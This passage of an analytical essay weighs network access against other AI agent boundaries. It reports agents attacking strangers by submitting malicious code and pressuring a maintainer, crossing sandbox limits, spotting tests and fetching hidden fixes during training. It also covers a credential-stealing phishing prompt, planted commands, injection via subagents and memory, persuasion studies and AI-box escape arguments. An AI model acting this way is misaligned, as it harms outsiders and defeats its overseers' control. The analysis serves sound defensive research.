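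Models may also notice that they are in a simulation. In every harmful run of Anthropic's exercise, the model correctly treated some part of the situation as fake. Järviniemi and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% may not predict what it would do on the real internet. A simulation can also make a model look safer than it is. Recent Claude models often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, whereas Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have behaved better because they recognised the test.

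Even with these doubts, the spread is difficult to explain without differences between the models. The UK tests on the real internet also suggest that the models differ. The problem isn't limited to hacking tasks. Anthropic gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could complete only by crossing a simulated sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 never did.

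Instructions also changed the model's behavior while the network stayed open. Anthropic replayed the point at which Opus 4.7 discovered the real company. Under the original conditions, the model engaged with the company's site in about 69% of replays, counting page reads as engagement. A banner on the site saying access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was reading. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

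Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary of its progress from just before it submitted the malicious code in the UK tests. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue with simulated tools. It kept attacking in every sample, though when asked directly it usually acknowledged that the attack would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples, a large improvement, but few operators would accept the three failures if the targets were real.

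Network obstacles sometimes prevented attacks when the model's own restraint did not. In the simulated scenarios, Opus 5 held back mostly because it reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 held back mainly because it reasoned that the attack would not work. In one case, Mythos 5 could not send email because the simulated network blocked the usual port, and could not create a GitHub account because of a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that such a model might attack more often where attacking is easier. Access restrictions therefore seem to matter most for models least inclined to restrain themselves.

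### What the incidents establish

On the necessity test, the incidents suggest that the agents needed some route out, but not necessarily open internet access. This assumes that isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, as the company believes. The worst run in the UK relied mainly on GitHub, with help from email and a file-transfer service. An allowlist that included GitHub would have let much of the attack through, as would a connector with permission to create accounts and post there.

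The difference test would require repeating the UK tests with the same agents on a closed network, and nobody has published such a repeat. Direct effects on outsiders would very likely be close to zero on a closed network, unless an agent found a way out. Against that baseline, the open network added unsanctioned actions to about a fifth of Mythos 5's runs and to very few of the other agents' runs. The UK tests used hard hacking tasks and no classifiers, so these figures cannot be applied to an agent that answers customers' emails.

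These agents started with no credentials for the systems they attacked and were working in fictional settings with no real data. Anthropic had considered such environments low-risk for that reason, but now regards an advanced agent as a substantial threat even without access to sensitive information. Withholding data and credentials from an agent therefore does not make an open internet connection harmless.

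The amount of harm depended heavily on the people and systems the agents encountered. The maintainer in the UK case and PyPI's security software in the Anthropic case limited the damage. A member of the public who was suspicious of the UK agent's code ran it inside an isolated container, where Mythos 5 briefly gained control and found nothing to steal. UK AISI says that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented harm, and that a more capable agent might overcome that vigilance.

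The model's disposition has a large effect only when the agent has a route out. Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 would both have almost no direct effect on strangers with the network fully closed, but the simulations put them at 60% and 0% with it open. An operator who opens the network therefore needs to know a good deal about how the model behaves, and the tests meant to show this do not yet agree on Mythos 5.1.

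## How a sandboxed agent affects the world through the people who read it

People can still read and act on the output of an agent that has no network access. One objection to the claim that internet access is the boundary that matters most is that the effects of those people's actions can be as large as those of anything an agent does online. The idea goes back to a debate in the early 2000s about whether people could safely keep an AI in a box.

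### The AI-box and oracle arguments

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, argued with people who thought an AI in sealed hardware would be harmless if it could only exchange text with its programmers. He replied that an AI far more intelligent than a human would persuade them to let it out, and offered to demonstrate this with a game.

In the AI-box experiment, two people talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours. One plays the AI, and the other plays a gatekeeper, who can decide in advance never to release it. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may reject any argument without giving a reason. The AI player cannot offer real money or win by a verbal trick. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays a small sum, $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Neither player may reveal what they said.

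Yudkowsky played the AI in both 2002 games. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* records that he won both, then lost two of three later games. In July 2002, he told a mailing list that the second win took about four hours. Another player, Tuxedage, also reported winning, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. These results are weak evidence about real AI systems, and Yudkowsky calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence". There were only a few games, the conversations are secret, and giving in cost the gatekeeper no more than $20 in the 2002 games.

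The rules also let the AI win only by being released, which would be odd if it could do just as much from inside the box. A gatekeeper does not lose by accepting a blueprint for an advanced device, or by giving the AI an "input-only" internet connection that can still send requests for web pages, although Yudkowsky considered both to be obvious ways for a real AI to get loose. The connection resembles the read-only access that OpenAI's agents had when they found a way to write to DseWiki.

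In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that even this narrow design is hard to control. An oracle might deceive or bribe its questioners, or give answers that indirectly lead to its release.

An oracle could also do damage without trying to escape. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Dreams of Friendliness* describes his worry about people using powers that no human could have invented, and he asks whether the oracle would consider the consequences of its answers. An accurate answer can be dangerous if the person who asked for it cannot foresee the effects of using it.

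Philosophers have also considered a "leakproof" design, in which an AI lives in a simulated world and nothing gets out. It runs into a more general problem that does not depend on the AI being cunning or even especially intelligent:

1. A system is useless if nobody ever reads its output or observes what it does, so anyone who builds one will want to look.
2. Looking can change what the reader does. If it never could, there would be no reason to look.
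3. A useful system can therefore affect the world, however tightly its operator closes the network.

This argument seems right, but it shows very little about how large the effects are. Step 2 covers both a developer who goes home early after reading that all the tests passed and a government that changes its economic policy on a model's advice. The argument also doesn't show whether the system has any control over what its readers do. To judge whether effects through readers can be comparable to those of an internet connection, we need to know how people respond to what AI systems write.

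### Running the code and following the advice

An agent's text can affect the world through a reader in at least four ways. The reader may run code the agent wrote, follow its advice, pass its text on to someone else, or be persuaded by its arguments to believe or do something. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's mediated environment covers all four ways, but the four differ in how much the reader contributes.

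People may run code without checking it, and it can take little to persuade them. Anthropic says the typical user of Claude Code installs software from untrusted sources several times a week. In February 2026, one of its researchers sent an employee an email that asked "can you run this for me?" and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up instructions, but one step had Claude read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

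A person wrote that prompt, but a sandboxed agent could write a similar one. The text had no access to anything until the employee ran it, with the employee's access, on a machine that had both credentials and a network connection. Anthropic thinks only limits on the environment would have worked here, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach. So even when the agent that writes the code is offline, the network boundary around the reader's machine may still matter.

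*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed its advice.

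In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, even though they had only talked about hobbies. The conversations about personal problems therefore account for a gap of 16 points. Nobody observed what the participants did, so the control figure may mean that people take up a chatbot's suggestions about almost anything, or that they tend to tell researchers they did.

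The trial provides little evidence that people become more careful when more is at stake. More than 60% of participants who received high-stakes advice reported following it. The researchers' software rated the stakes by how serious and reversible the advised action was and how much time it would take. But only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter blocked those before anyone read them. Discussing a personal problem also had no lasting effect on well-being compared with chatting about hobbies, so a high rate of following advice does not necessarily mean a large effect on people's lives.

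Counting individual recommendations gives lower figures. In *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (2025), a study of sleep advice, the median user followed 48% of the recommendations from a chatbot that took account of personal data and surroundings, compared with 37% for a more generic one. People who say they followed a chatbot's advice may well have ignored about half of it.

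People seem willing to ask chatbots for advice, including on serious matters. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that after a week of seeking advice from chatbots, participants felt more comfortable asking a chatbot than a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* summarises an Anthropic report on people who asked Claude for personal guidance. Health made up 27% of those conversations and careers 26%, and the questions included medication doses and infant care. Some users said they asked Claude because they could not afford a professional.

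### Passing the text on

An agent can also influence people who never use it, through those who read its output. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a healthcare experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot. Their doctors prescribed less and ordered more tests. The change occurred mainly among doctors who said they were open to patients' input, and was largely absent among those who emphasised their own authority.

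This is good evidence of a mediated effect, because the random assignment makes it unlikely that the patients with a chatbot had different needs. The chatbot also affected many separate consultations in the same direction. But the differences in the doctors' practice disappeared as soon as the experiment ended, which suggests that the chatbot influenced doctors only while their patients were using it.

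Text can also reach readers its sender did not intend, including AI agents. After the phishing exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat service, to warn colleagues and discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's AI agents read Slack. The staff added distinctive text to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

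### Persuading the reader

Someone who asks for advice already wants help with a decision. Persuasion can affect the world more than advice if it leads people to do things they were not considering. Three large sets of experiments have measured how well AI does this through text alone.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% further than a 200-word message it had written, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved it 52% further. A sandboxed agent that can only file a report is therefore likely to persuade fewer people than one that can converse with its readers. A month later,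 between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Changing a person's opinion affects the rest of the world only if the person acts on it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did. They recruited 14,779 UK adults and had models encourage them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. The conversations averaged about seven minutes and, compared with a neutral conversation, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

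Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the earlier experiment, the correlation between opinion change and extra petition signatures was close to zero. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause, so the models were mostly getting people to act on views they already held. Signing a petition is also easy, and the participants were paid for their attention, so the experiment doesn't show that the same conversation could get people to do something demanding or dangerous.

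*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with skilled humans across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a test with real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

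Much of the advantage came from the amount of text. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its effect fell by about four points and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, but most of the effect remained. An operator could therefore make an agent less persuasive by limiting how much it writes, although this would probably make it less useful too.

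The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. By four and a half months, the AI no longer affected whether people would make a new donation. But the charity had already received the money people gave on the day, so a short-lived influence can have a lasting result if the reader acts quickly.

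### When the reader is a program

In some workplaces, another program reads an agent's output and acts on it. The agent's effect is then direct, even without internet access, because no person has to act on the output or pass it on.

A software project can contain a settings file that tells Claude Code to run commands. Until early 2026, Claude Code read this file at startup, before asking the developer whether to trust the folder. An attacker could put a command in the file, and it would run as soon as a developer opened the project. An offline agent could in principle have done the same by writing such a file into a project that someone later opened on a connected computer. Anthropic received three reports of flaws of this general kind and changed Claude Code to wait for the developer's answer before it reads or runs anything from the project.

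The risk grows when agents read one another's work. Anthropic describes a main agent that hands parts of a task to other agents and reads what they send back. If the main agent trusts their summaries more than raw web pages, it can be more likely to follow an instruction planted on a page when a summary repeats it. Agents also keep notes and memory files that they reload in later sessions, so a planted instruction can take effect after the original task has finished.

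If a company's live servers automatically install whatever a sandboxed agent writes, the agent can change those servers even with its network connection closed. An operator who lists an agent's outbound routes should therefore include every program that reads its output.

### Slow, few, selective and answerable

Someone who thinks internet access matters most can accept all this evidence and still say that readers are a poor substitute for an internet connection. An agent usually has few readers, and they are slow, choose what to act on, and are accountable for what they do.

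People act more slowly than a networked agent can. The participants in the advice trial had weeks to act, whereas Mythos 5 could publish a malicious package and have it running on strangers' computers within an hour. The delay gives someone a chance to notice a problem, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the effects, because many readers can act at the same time.

The number of people who read a sandboxed agent's output depends on the product. A coding agent inside a company may have only one reader. Luettgau and colleagues cite estimates that up to 10% of the world's population regularly uses language models and that up to 20% of those users ask for personal advice. If both upper estimates are right, about 160 million people ask language models for personal advice. A model with a consistent bias can give many of them the same bad advice in separate conversations.

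The more serious limit is that a sandboxed agent cannot go looking for readers. The researchers who compared AI with debaters make the related point that being persuasive does not give a system access to the people it is supposed to persuade, and that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. In the UK tests, Mythos 5 needed the internet to find and pressure the maintainer. Internet access can therefore increase the effects an agent has through people as well as its direct effects.

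Selectivity is harder to assess, because the 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests doesn't show which requests users refused. If one request in every 100 was harmful, users could have refused all the harmful requests or approved them all, and the overall rate could still be 93%.

Approval fatigue, the loss of attention as requests pile up, is better evidence that people become less selective. Experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for signs of trouble. Anthropic warns that this works only if users are technical and attentive enough to notice those signs, which gets harder as agents write more complicated commands.

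In the other experiments, readers did filter what they received. Some doctors resisted what their patients brought from a chatbot, and users of the sleep chatbots ignored at least half of the recommendations. But readers are much worse at filtering by accuracy. In the comparison with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People can reject advice they find inconvenient and still believe a false reason for following the rest.

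Readers are also accountable in a way that an agent is not. An employer can question a developer who installs bad code, and a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug may lose the right to practise. This gives people a reason to check before they act, but checking helps only if they can recognize what they are looking at. The employee in the phishing exercise saw routine instructions, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same script would have done what Claude did. As models produce work that fewer people can evaluate, readers may remain responsible for decisions they cannot judge.

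### Comparing the number of actions

A made-up example shows why the number of readers matters so much. Suppose an online agent takes one action outside its sandbox every minute, all day. That comes to 1,440 actions. Suppose also that an offline model has a million readers and that 5% of them act on something it wrote once that day:

1,000,000 × 0.05 = 50,000 actions

The offline model leads to about 35 times as many actions as the online agent. At the same 5% rate, it would need only 28,800 readers to match the online agent. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets one agent against a model holding many conversations at once. An operator could roughly close the gap by running 35 online agents.

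The 5% is an assumption, and it includes actions that readers would have taken anyway. The petition experiments exclude such actions by comparing against a control group. If a conversation raises the chance of signing by 12.8 percentage points, then 11,250 conversations produce 1,440 additional signatures. But 11,250 people would still have to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot, which is much harder to arrange when nobody is paying them.

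The total number of actions also doesn't show who chose them. Most of the offline model's readers asked their own questions and decided what to do with the answers. One may have changed a recipe and another left a job. The readers' 50,000 actions don't serve a common purpose unless the model consistently pushes people in one direction, as the patients' chatbot apparently did. The online agent, by contrast, can choose all 1,440 of its actions to serve a single plan.

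A networked agent can also choose its targets, as Mythos 5 did when it pressured the one person who could approve its code. A chatbot has to wait for such a person to use it, and may not know when one does. But among a million readers, some probably hold positions like that. If one is a government minister, a single piece of advice could matter more than all the other actions in the example.

Finally, it matters whether someone can stop the actions. UK AISI stopped its agents quickly once it noticed them, but needed GitHub's help to remove what they had left online. The company behind an offline model can withdraw it just as quickly, and readers who have not yet acted can still decide not to. Those who have acted may be much harder to find than an agent's GitHub account, because no log connects what they did to what they read.

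### Which sense of "most consequential" survives

The claim that an agent needs internet access to affect the world is false if effects through people count. An AI system can change what doctors prescribe or how much people give to charity through text that a person reads. If only direct effects count, the claim holds once "internet access" is broadened to "some route out of the sandbox", since a program that acts on the agent's output can also provide one.

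The difference test holds up better. An agent keeps its existing readers when an operator connects it to the internet, so their actions appear on both sides of the comparison and largely cancel out. The remaining difference is what the agent can now do by itself, plus its influence over people it could not reach before. That difference is not necessarily small just because a sandboxed agent already has some effect.

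The number of readers is a serious challenge to the claim that internet access adds more than any other change in access would. A limit on who can talk to a model counts as an access boundary under the broad definition, because it also limits whom the model can contact. Giving an offline model a million readers instead of one could easily extend its effects more than connecting it to the internet and leaving it with one reader. But for a coding agent that will only ever report to one developer, the connection probably adds more.

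Having a reader does little to sort agents, because every useful agent either has one or feeds its output to a program. The number of readers and what they can do separate agents much better. A sandboxed model that advises a central bank has the same network access as one that tidies one person's spreadsheets, but they shouldn't be expected to have the same effect on the world.

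## Whether deployed agents are already networked

The second objection is that internet access now distinguishes between agents no better than having a reader does. If nearly every agent in use is online, a company choosing one has little choice about internet access.

A survey of products from the end of 2025 gives this objection some support, but the default settings of several leading coding and office agents in 2026 give it much less.

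### Thirty agents in a 2025 survey

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Five are browser-based agents, which need to be online because they click, type and move around web pages for the user. Twelve, including Claude Code and ChatGPT's agent, are chat applications with tools, and the other 13 are platforms for automating office work. Twenty of the 30 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connectors. Staufer and colleagues found a documented sandbox or virtual machine for only nine.

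These totals cover only agents that act on their surroundings, which in practice meant agents that could write to a computer and choose their own tools. Systems that only answer questions did not qualify, however many people use them, so the totals don't show that most agents are online and unconfined. Staufer and colleagues also left out coding-only assistants and agents that companies run internally, so the index would not cover agents like those behind the incidents of July 2026.

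The figure of nine also depends on what developers chose to publish, because Staufer and colleagues worked from public information and did not test how the agents behaved. They wrote "None found" where they found nothing, and "None" only where they had confirmed a feature was absent. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, and they received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Some of the other 21 agents may well run in sandboxes that their developers never described.

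An agent with a documented sandbox may still have internet access. The nine agents with documented sandboxes are mainly coding tools and browser agents, and a browser agent inside a virtual machine still visits live websites. An agent that supports connectors may also lack access to the open internet, since a connector may lead only to a company's own database. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, work mostly with a business's internal databases and tools. Staufer and colleagues call this a "natural sandbox" that limits the agents' outside impact, although an event can trigger Breeze to update those systems without approval.

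The index is therefore decent evidence that most prominent agents can reach something beyond their own machine, though only weak evidence that they can reach everything. It also suggests that network access can vary within a single product. For example, ChatGPT's agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. Its browser can use live websites, but the terminal where it runs commands has only limited network access.

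### Default settings in 2026

The developers' documentation gives more detail. Anthropic describes Claude's settings in *Cloud environments*, *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, *Create and edit files with Claude* and its guide to the Claude Code sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* covers Codex, and Cursor's *Run Modes* and *Security & Network* cover the agents in its code editor. Most of these settings are from autumn 2026, but those for Codex date from June and those for Cursor's cloud agents from April.

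The table shows the network access of the code an agent runs. Web search and connectors often follow other rules.

| Product | Where the code runs | Default network access | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, local | User's computer | The computer's own connection, subject to permission prompts; the optional sandbox starts with no allowed domains | User; administrators can require the sandbox |
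| Claude Code, cloud | Anthropic's virtual machine | Package registries and other sites on a built-in allowlist | User, or the organisation's owners for a shared environment |
| Claude Cowork, Team plan | Anthropic's servers or a virtual machine on the user's computer | Package managers only | Organisation's owners |
| Claude Cowork, Enterprise plan | Same as the Team plan | None for new organisations | Organisation's owners |
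| OpenAI Codex, local | User's computer | None | User; administrators can set rules |
| OpenAI Codex, cloud | OpenAI's container | Online during setup, offline once the agent starts | User, separately for each environment |
| Cursor, desktop | User's computer | A built-in allowlist plus any sites the user adds | User; team administrators can override |
| Cursor, cloud | Cursor's virtual machine | Any public address | User; Enterprise administrators can lock it |

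The planted command in OpenAI's bug report tries to send a commit message to an attacker's server, and these differences determine whether it would succeed. It would fail in the cloud version of Codex. It should also fail in the cloud version of Claude Code, unless the attacker controls a site on the allowlist. It would work in Cursor's cloud agent, because that agent can reach any public address and runs commands without asking. Cursor warns customers about this risk.

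On the user's own computer, Codex would ask before running a command that needs the network, and Claude Code normally would too. Cursor's desktop agent would run the command in a sandbox that blocks the request. It could then retry outside the sandbox, but a classifier would review that attempt first. All of these products do similar work, and a buyer who knew only that they were "AI coding agents" could not predict which would leak the message.

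The built-in allowlists are fairly broad. Cursor's includes GitHub and PyPI, the two sites central to Mythos 5's worst attacks. An agent needs more than access to PyPI to publish there, and the allowlist might have blocked the email provider that Mythos 5 used to open its account. But Cursor tells customers not to allow every address in one region of Amazon's file storage, because an attacker could have the agent upload files to storage the attacker controls. The same reasoning seems to apply to Cursor's default list, which allows every address under Cloudflare's storage domain.

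These products are not steadily moving towards open access. When cloud Codex got internet access in June 2025, OpenAI left it off by default. Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the "complex tradeoffs" involved. Access was still off by default a year later. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, now sells sandboxes for agents. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, these block outgoing traffic unless a rule allows it. However, Docker also asks new users to pick a starting set of rules, and one option allows all outgoing connections over TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses.

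### The 84% reduction and how firm a default is

Claude Code could originally read files freely but had to ask the user before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic introduced a sandbox in *Beyond permission prompts*, describing it as a way for users to define which folders and network hosts the agent can reach.

Anthropic reported that permission prompts fell by 84% afterwards, which is good evidence that a closed network has practical value. The figure counts only prompts, not the harmful actions that the old prompts caught or the new sandbox blocks, so it does not measure safety.

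"Network denied by default" also describes only Claude Code's sandbox, which in October 2026 was still off until someone turned it on. The sandbox runs on Windows only through a Linux layer, and if a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands outside the sandbox unless the user has set it to stop instead.

Even with the sandbox on, Claude Code may retry a blocked command outside it. The user's permission mode determines who approves the retry, and in the most permissive mode nobody does. Users can turn this fallback off. Unless the user or an administrator has locked the sandbox, the settings file in a project folder can also name commands to run outside it. A downloaded project can therefore affect which commands are sandboxed, although the commands it names still go through the ordinary permission checks.

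In organisations, the person responsible for security may not control agents' network access. A Cursor team administrator can set a default for cloud agents, but members can override it unless the company has an Enterprise plan and locks the policy. In the cloud version of Claude Code, administrators cannot apply one allowlist to every member's environment. They can create a shared environment with their chosen list, but members can still use their own environments.

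The table shows the defaults that the companies consider a reasonable starting point, but not how many users keep them. A user whose task needs a library from an unlisted site has a good reason to widen the agent's network access, and may never restrict it again. The table therefore probably makes agents look more restricted than they are in practice.

### Web tools and connectors

An agent's code can be offline while the agent reads the web through another tool. Codex does this to a limited extent, because by default its web search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of contacting the websites themselves. OpenAI says this lowers the risk of prompt injection but still advises users not to trust the results, since the index could contain a planted instruction. The user can switch to live pages, and Codex switches automatically when the user gives it full access to the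 computer.

Claude Code's web search and page-fetching tools run outside its sandbox. The sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't restrict them, although the product's permission rules do. Connectors on the user's computer also run outside the sandbox and have all of the user's own access.

On the Enterprise plan, the code that Claude Cowork runs has no network access by default. But Cowork can also use a browser built into the desktop app, which Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes as on unless the organisation has turned it off. Anthropic blocks high-risk sites and runs safety checks on each browser action. A planted instruction that fails in a script might still work if the agent carries it out in the browser and the checks miss it.

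Cowork's page-fetching tool is more limited. It opens only search results and addresses the user has shared, which should make it harder for an attacker to get the agent to leak private data by requesting a web address that contains it.

It is not always clear which tools an organisation's network setting covers. The same Anthropic guide says the setting does not apply to web fetching, but the architecture overview says it does when Cowork runs on the user's computer. The two documents may describe different kinds of session. Anthropic's *Web tools* describes an allowlist for Claude Desktop that covers fetching pages but not searches that the model provider runs on its own servers. An administrator who chooses "no network access" would have to test each tool to know whether it was blocked.

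Connectors raise the same problem. In the cloud version of Claude Code, connector traffic passes through Anthropic's servers, so the agent can use a connector even when the service behind it is not on the allowlist. GitHub traffic also has its own route, which stays available at every level of network access. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* seems to address this kind of arrangement when it advises developers to set network access according to where each tool connection runs.

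A separate route can be stricter than an allowlist, though. Anthropic's GitHub proxy, a server that sits between the agent and GitHub, blocks the agent from deleting branches, the parallel versions of a project's code. It also blocks programmatic requests about any project the user has not attached to the session. In the UK tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's project. An agent behind this proxy could do that by the same route only if its user had attached the project.

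Claude Science, a tool for scientists, has the same split. According to Anthropic's *Network requirements*, it runs code behind an allowlist that each member manages by default, while the application searches the scientific literature over its own connections.

### Network rules in training systems

Developers also have to decide what an agent can reach during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and the training system rewards the attempts that score well. Two technical reports from 2026 describe systems with partial network access.

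Reflection, an AI company, explains in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that agents need the network to install software and use services. It restricts their access because they could harm outside systems through their behaviour or just by sending too many requests. Beam's training produced over 100 million attempts in four weeks. If each attempt had sent one request to the same public server, that server would have received about 41 requests a second throughout that period.

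Reflection's system checks each sandbox's traffic against a policy that can allow, block or redirect a connection. Requests for software packages can go to internal mirrors or saved copies of a registry, although some traffic still reaches the outside. The system logs each sandbox's requests separately. Reflection enforces these rules independently of the barrier that keeps an agent inside its sandbox, so the network policy stays the same whichever kind of sandbox a task needs.

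In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in teams of up to nine agents across 147 kinds of task. They turned the network off where they could. Elsewhere, they gave each sandbox an ordered list of rules that could allow or block a request by its host, path and type, and any request the rules didn't cover was blocked. They enforced the rules outside the sandbox because the agents had nearly complete control inside it.

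Zarov and colleagues worried mainly about cheating. Many of the tasks asked agents to fix a bug in a real open-source project whose developers had already published the solution. After the researchers removed that solution from the project history in one set of tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

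Blocking GitHub would not have been enough, because a public registry for Go software also serves later versions of the same projects. Zarov and colleagues therefore had to block those projects before allowing the rest of the registry. Some tasks also needed wider access during setup, so their system tightens the rules before the agent's first command and closes every connection that the earlier rules had allowed. The cloud version of Codex similarly goes offline after setup, before the agent starts work.

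They conclude that "network access is a policy, not a switch." This also fits the products in the table, most of which have several settings between open and closed. But the Avalon-M1 evidence mostly concerns whether an agent can find an answer it should not have, which could matter a great deal to a developer even if the agent affected no one outside. Reflection's concern about harm to other people's systems is more relevant to the claim that internet access matters most.

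### A boundary inside the product

The objection is right about products. Nearly all the agents described here can reach an outside system, at least through a web tool or a connector, and few buyers will find a general-purpose agent that can't. Asking whether an agent on sale is online is therefore no longer very useful.

The boundary still exists, but it now runs between parts of one product and between customers of the same product. A single agent may have a live browser, a search tool that reads from an index, and a shell with no connection. One company can limit Cursor's cloud agents to a short allowlist while another lets them reach every public address, and the planted command would leak the commit message only at the second. On the sorting test, internet access still separates configurations well, although it no longer separates products.

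Some agents, such as browser agents, leave less room for this because they need web access to work. Their operators have to protect against harm in other ways, for example by limiting which sites the agent can visit or requiring approval for certain steps. Staufer and colleagues found that Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, continues without such approval once the user has given it a task, and they found no documented sandbox for it. The objection is close to correct for an agent like that.

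The difference test doesn't depend on how common network access is, because one agent would gain the same from it even if every other agent were online. Widespread access could even make the boundary more important in total, because it would add to the effects of many agents at once.

OpenAI still treats network access as something to decide in its own work. Its *Running Codex safely* describes how the company runs Codex internally with network policies and settings that it manages centrally.

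Outsiders have much less information. Only seven of the 30 agents in the index publish stable identifying details that a website can check, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT's agent is the only one that signs its requests so that a site can verify where they came from. The owner of a small website often cannot tell that a visitor is an agent, and cannot see which network settings its operator chose.

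## Network access compared with credentials, private data, write permission and approval

Internet access matters most only if it adds more danger than any other setting an operator controls. The coding agent also becomes more dangerous if its operator gives it a key to the company's live database, a folder of customer records or permission to act without asking. The best-known rules for securing agents attribute the danger to one agent having several of these at once, and do not rank them.

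### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into handing over the data, because a language model receives all its input as one stretch of text and cannot reliably tell its operator's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page or email. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, since the agent then has no private data to steal, never reads the attacker's instructions, or cannot send the data out.

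An agent can have the outside communication in the trifecta with much less than open internet access. Willison points out that it can pass stolen data to an attacker by loading an image or showing the user a link to click. A single connector can supply all three parts of the trifecta. GitHub's official connector could read bug reports from strangers, open private projects and publish changes, so an attacker could use it to steal private code even if the agent had no other connection.

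Still, two things about the trifecta favour the view that network access is special. First, open internet access supplies two of the three ingredients, strangers' text and a way to send data out, so an agent that already holds private data needs only that access to become vulnerable. Second, when researchers reported such attacks on more than a dozen products, the vendors usually fixed them by closing the outgoing channel. They may have done so only because the channel was the easiest ingredient to remove. For example, an email assistant needs private mail and messages from strangers to be useful, but it can work without loading images from unknown sites.

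The trifecta covers only the theft of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

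An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, for example through human approval. An agent can have the last property without internet access, because "change state" includes deleting a database.

Two of Meta's examples satisfy the rule and show that it treats network and internal access evenly. A research assistant may browse the whole web and fill in forms, provided it has little private information and no logged-in accounts. An internal coding agent may change a company's production systems (the live systems its customers or staff rely on) with few human checks, provided filters keep out material from untrusted authors.

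Meta also says that a prompt injection would have "no meaningful impact" on an email agent without sensitive access. The incidents of July 2026 make this hard to accept as a general claim, because agents with an open connection and no private data attacked strangers. Those agents were not following an injected instruction, and Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. But a prompt injection could lead to the same attacks. The rule mainly protects the agent's user, so it probably understates the harm a connected agent can do to other people.

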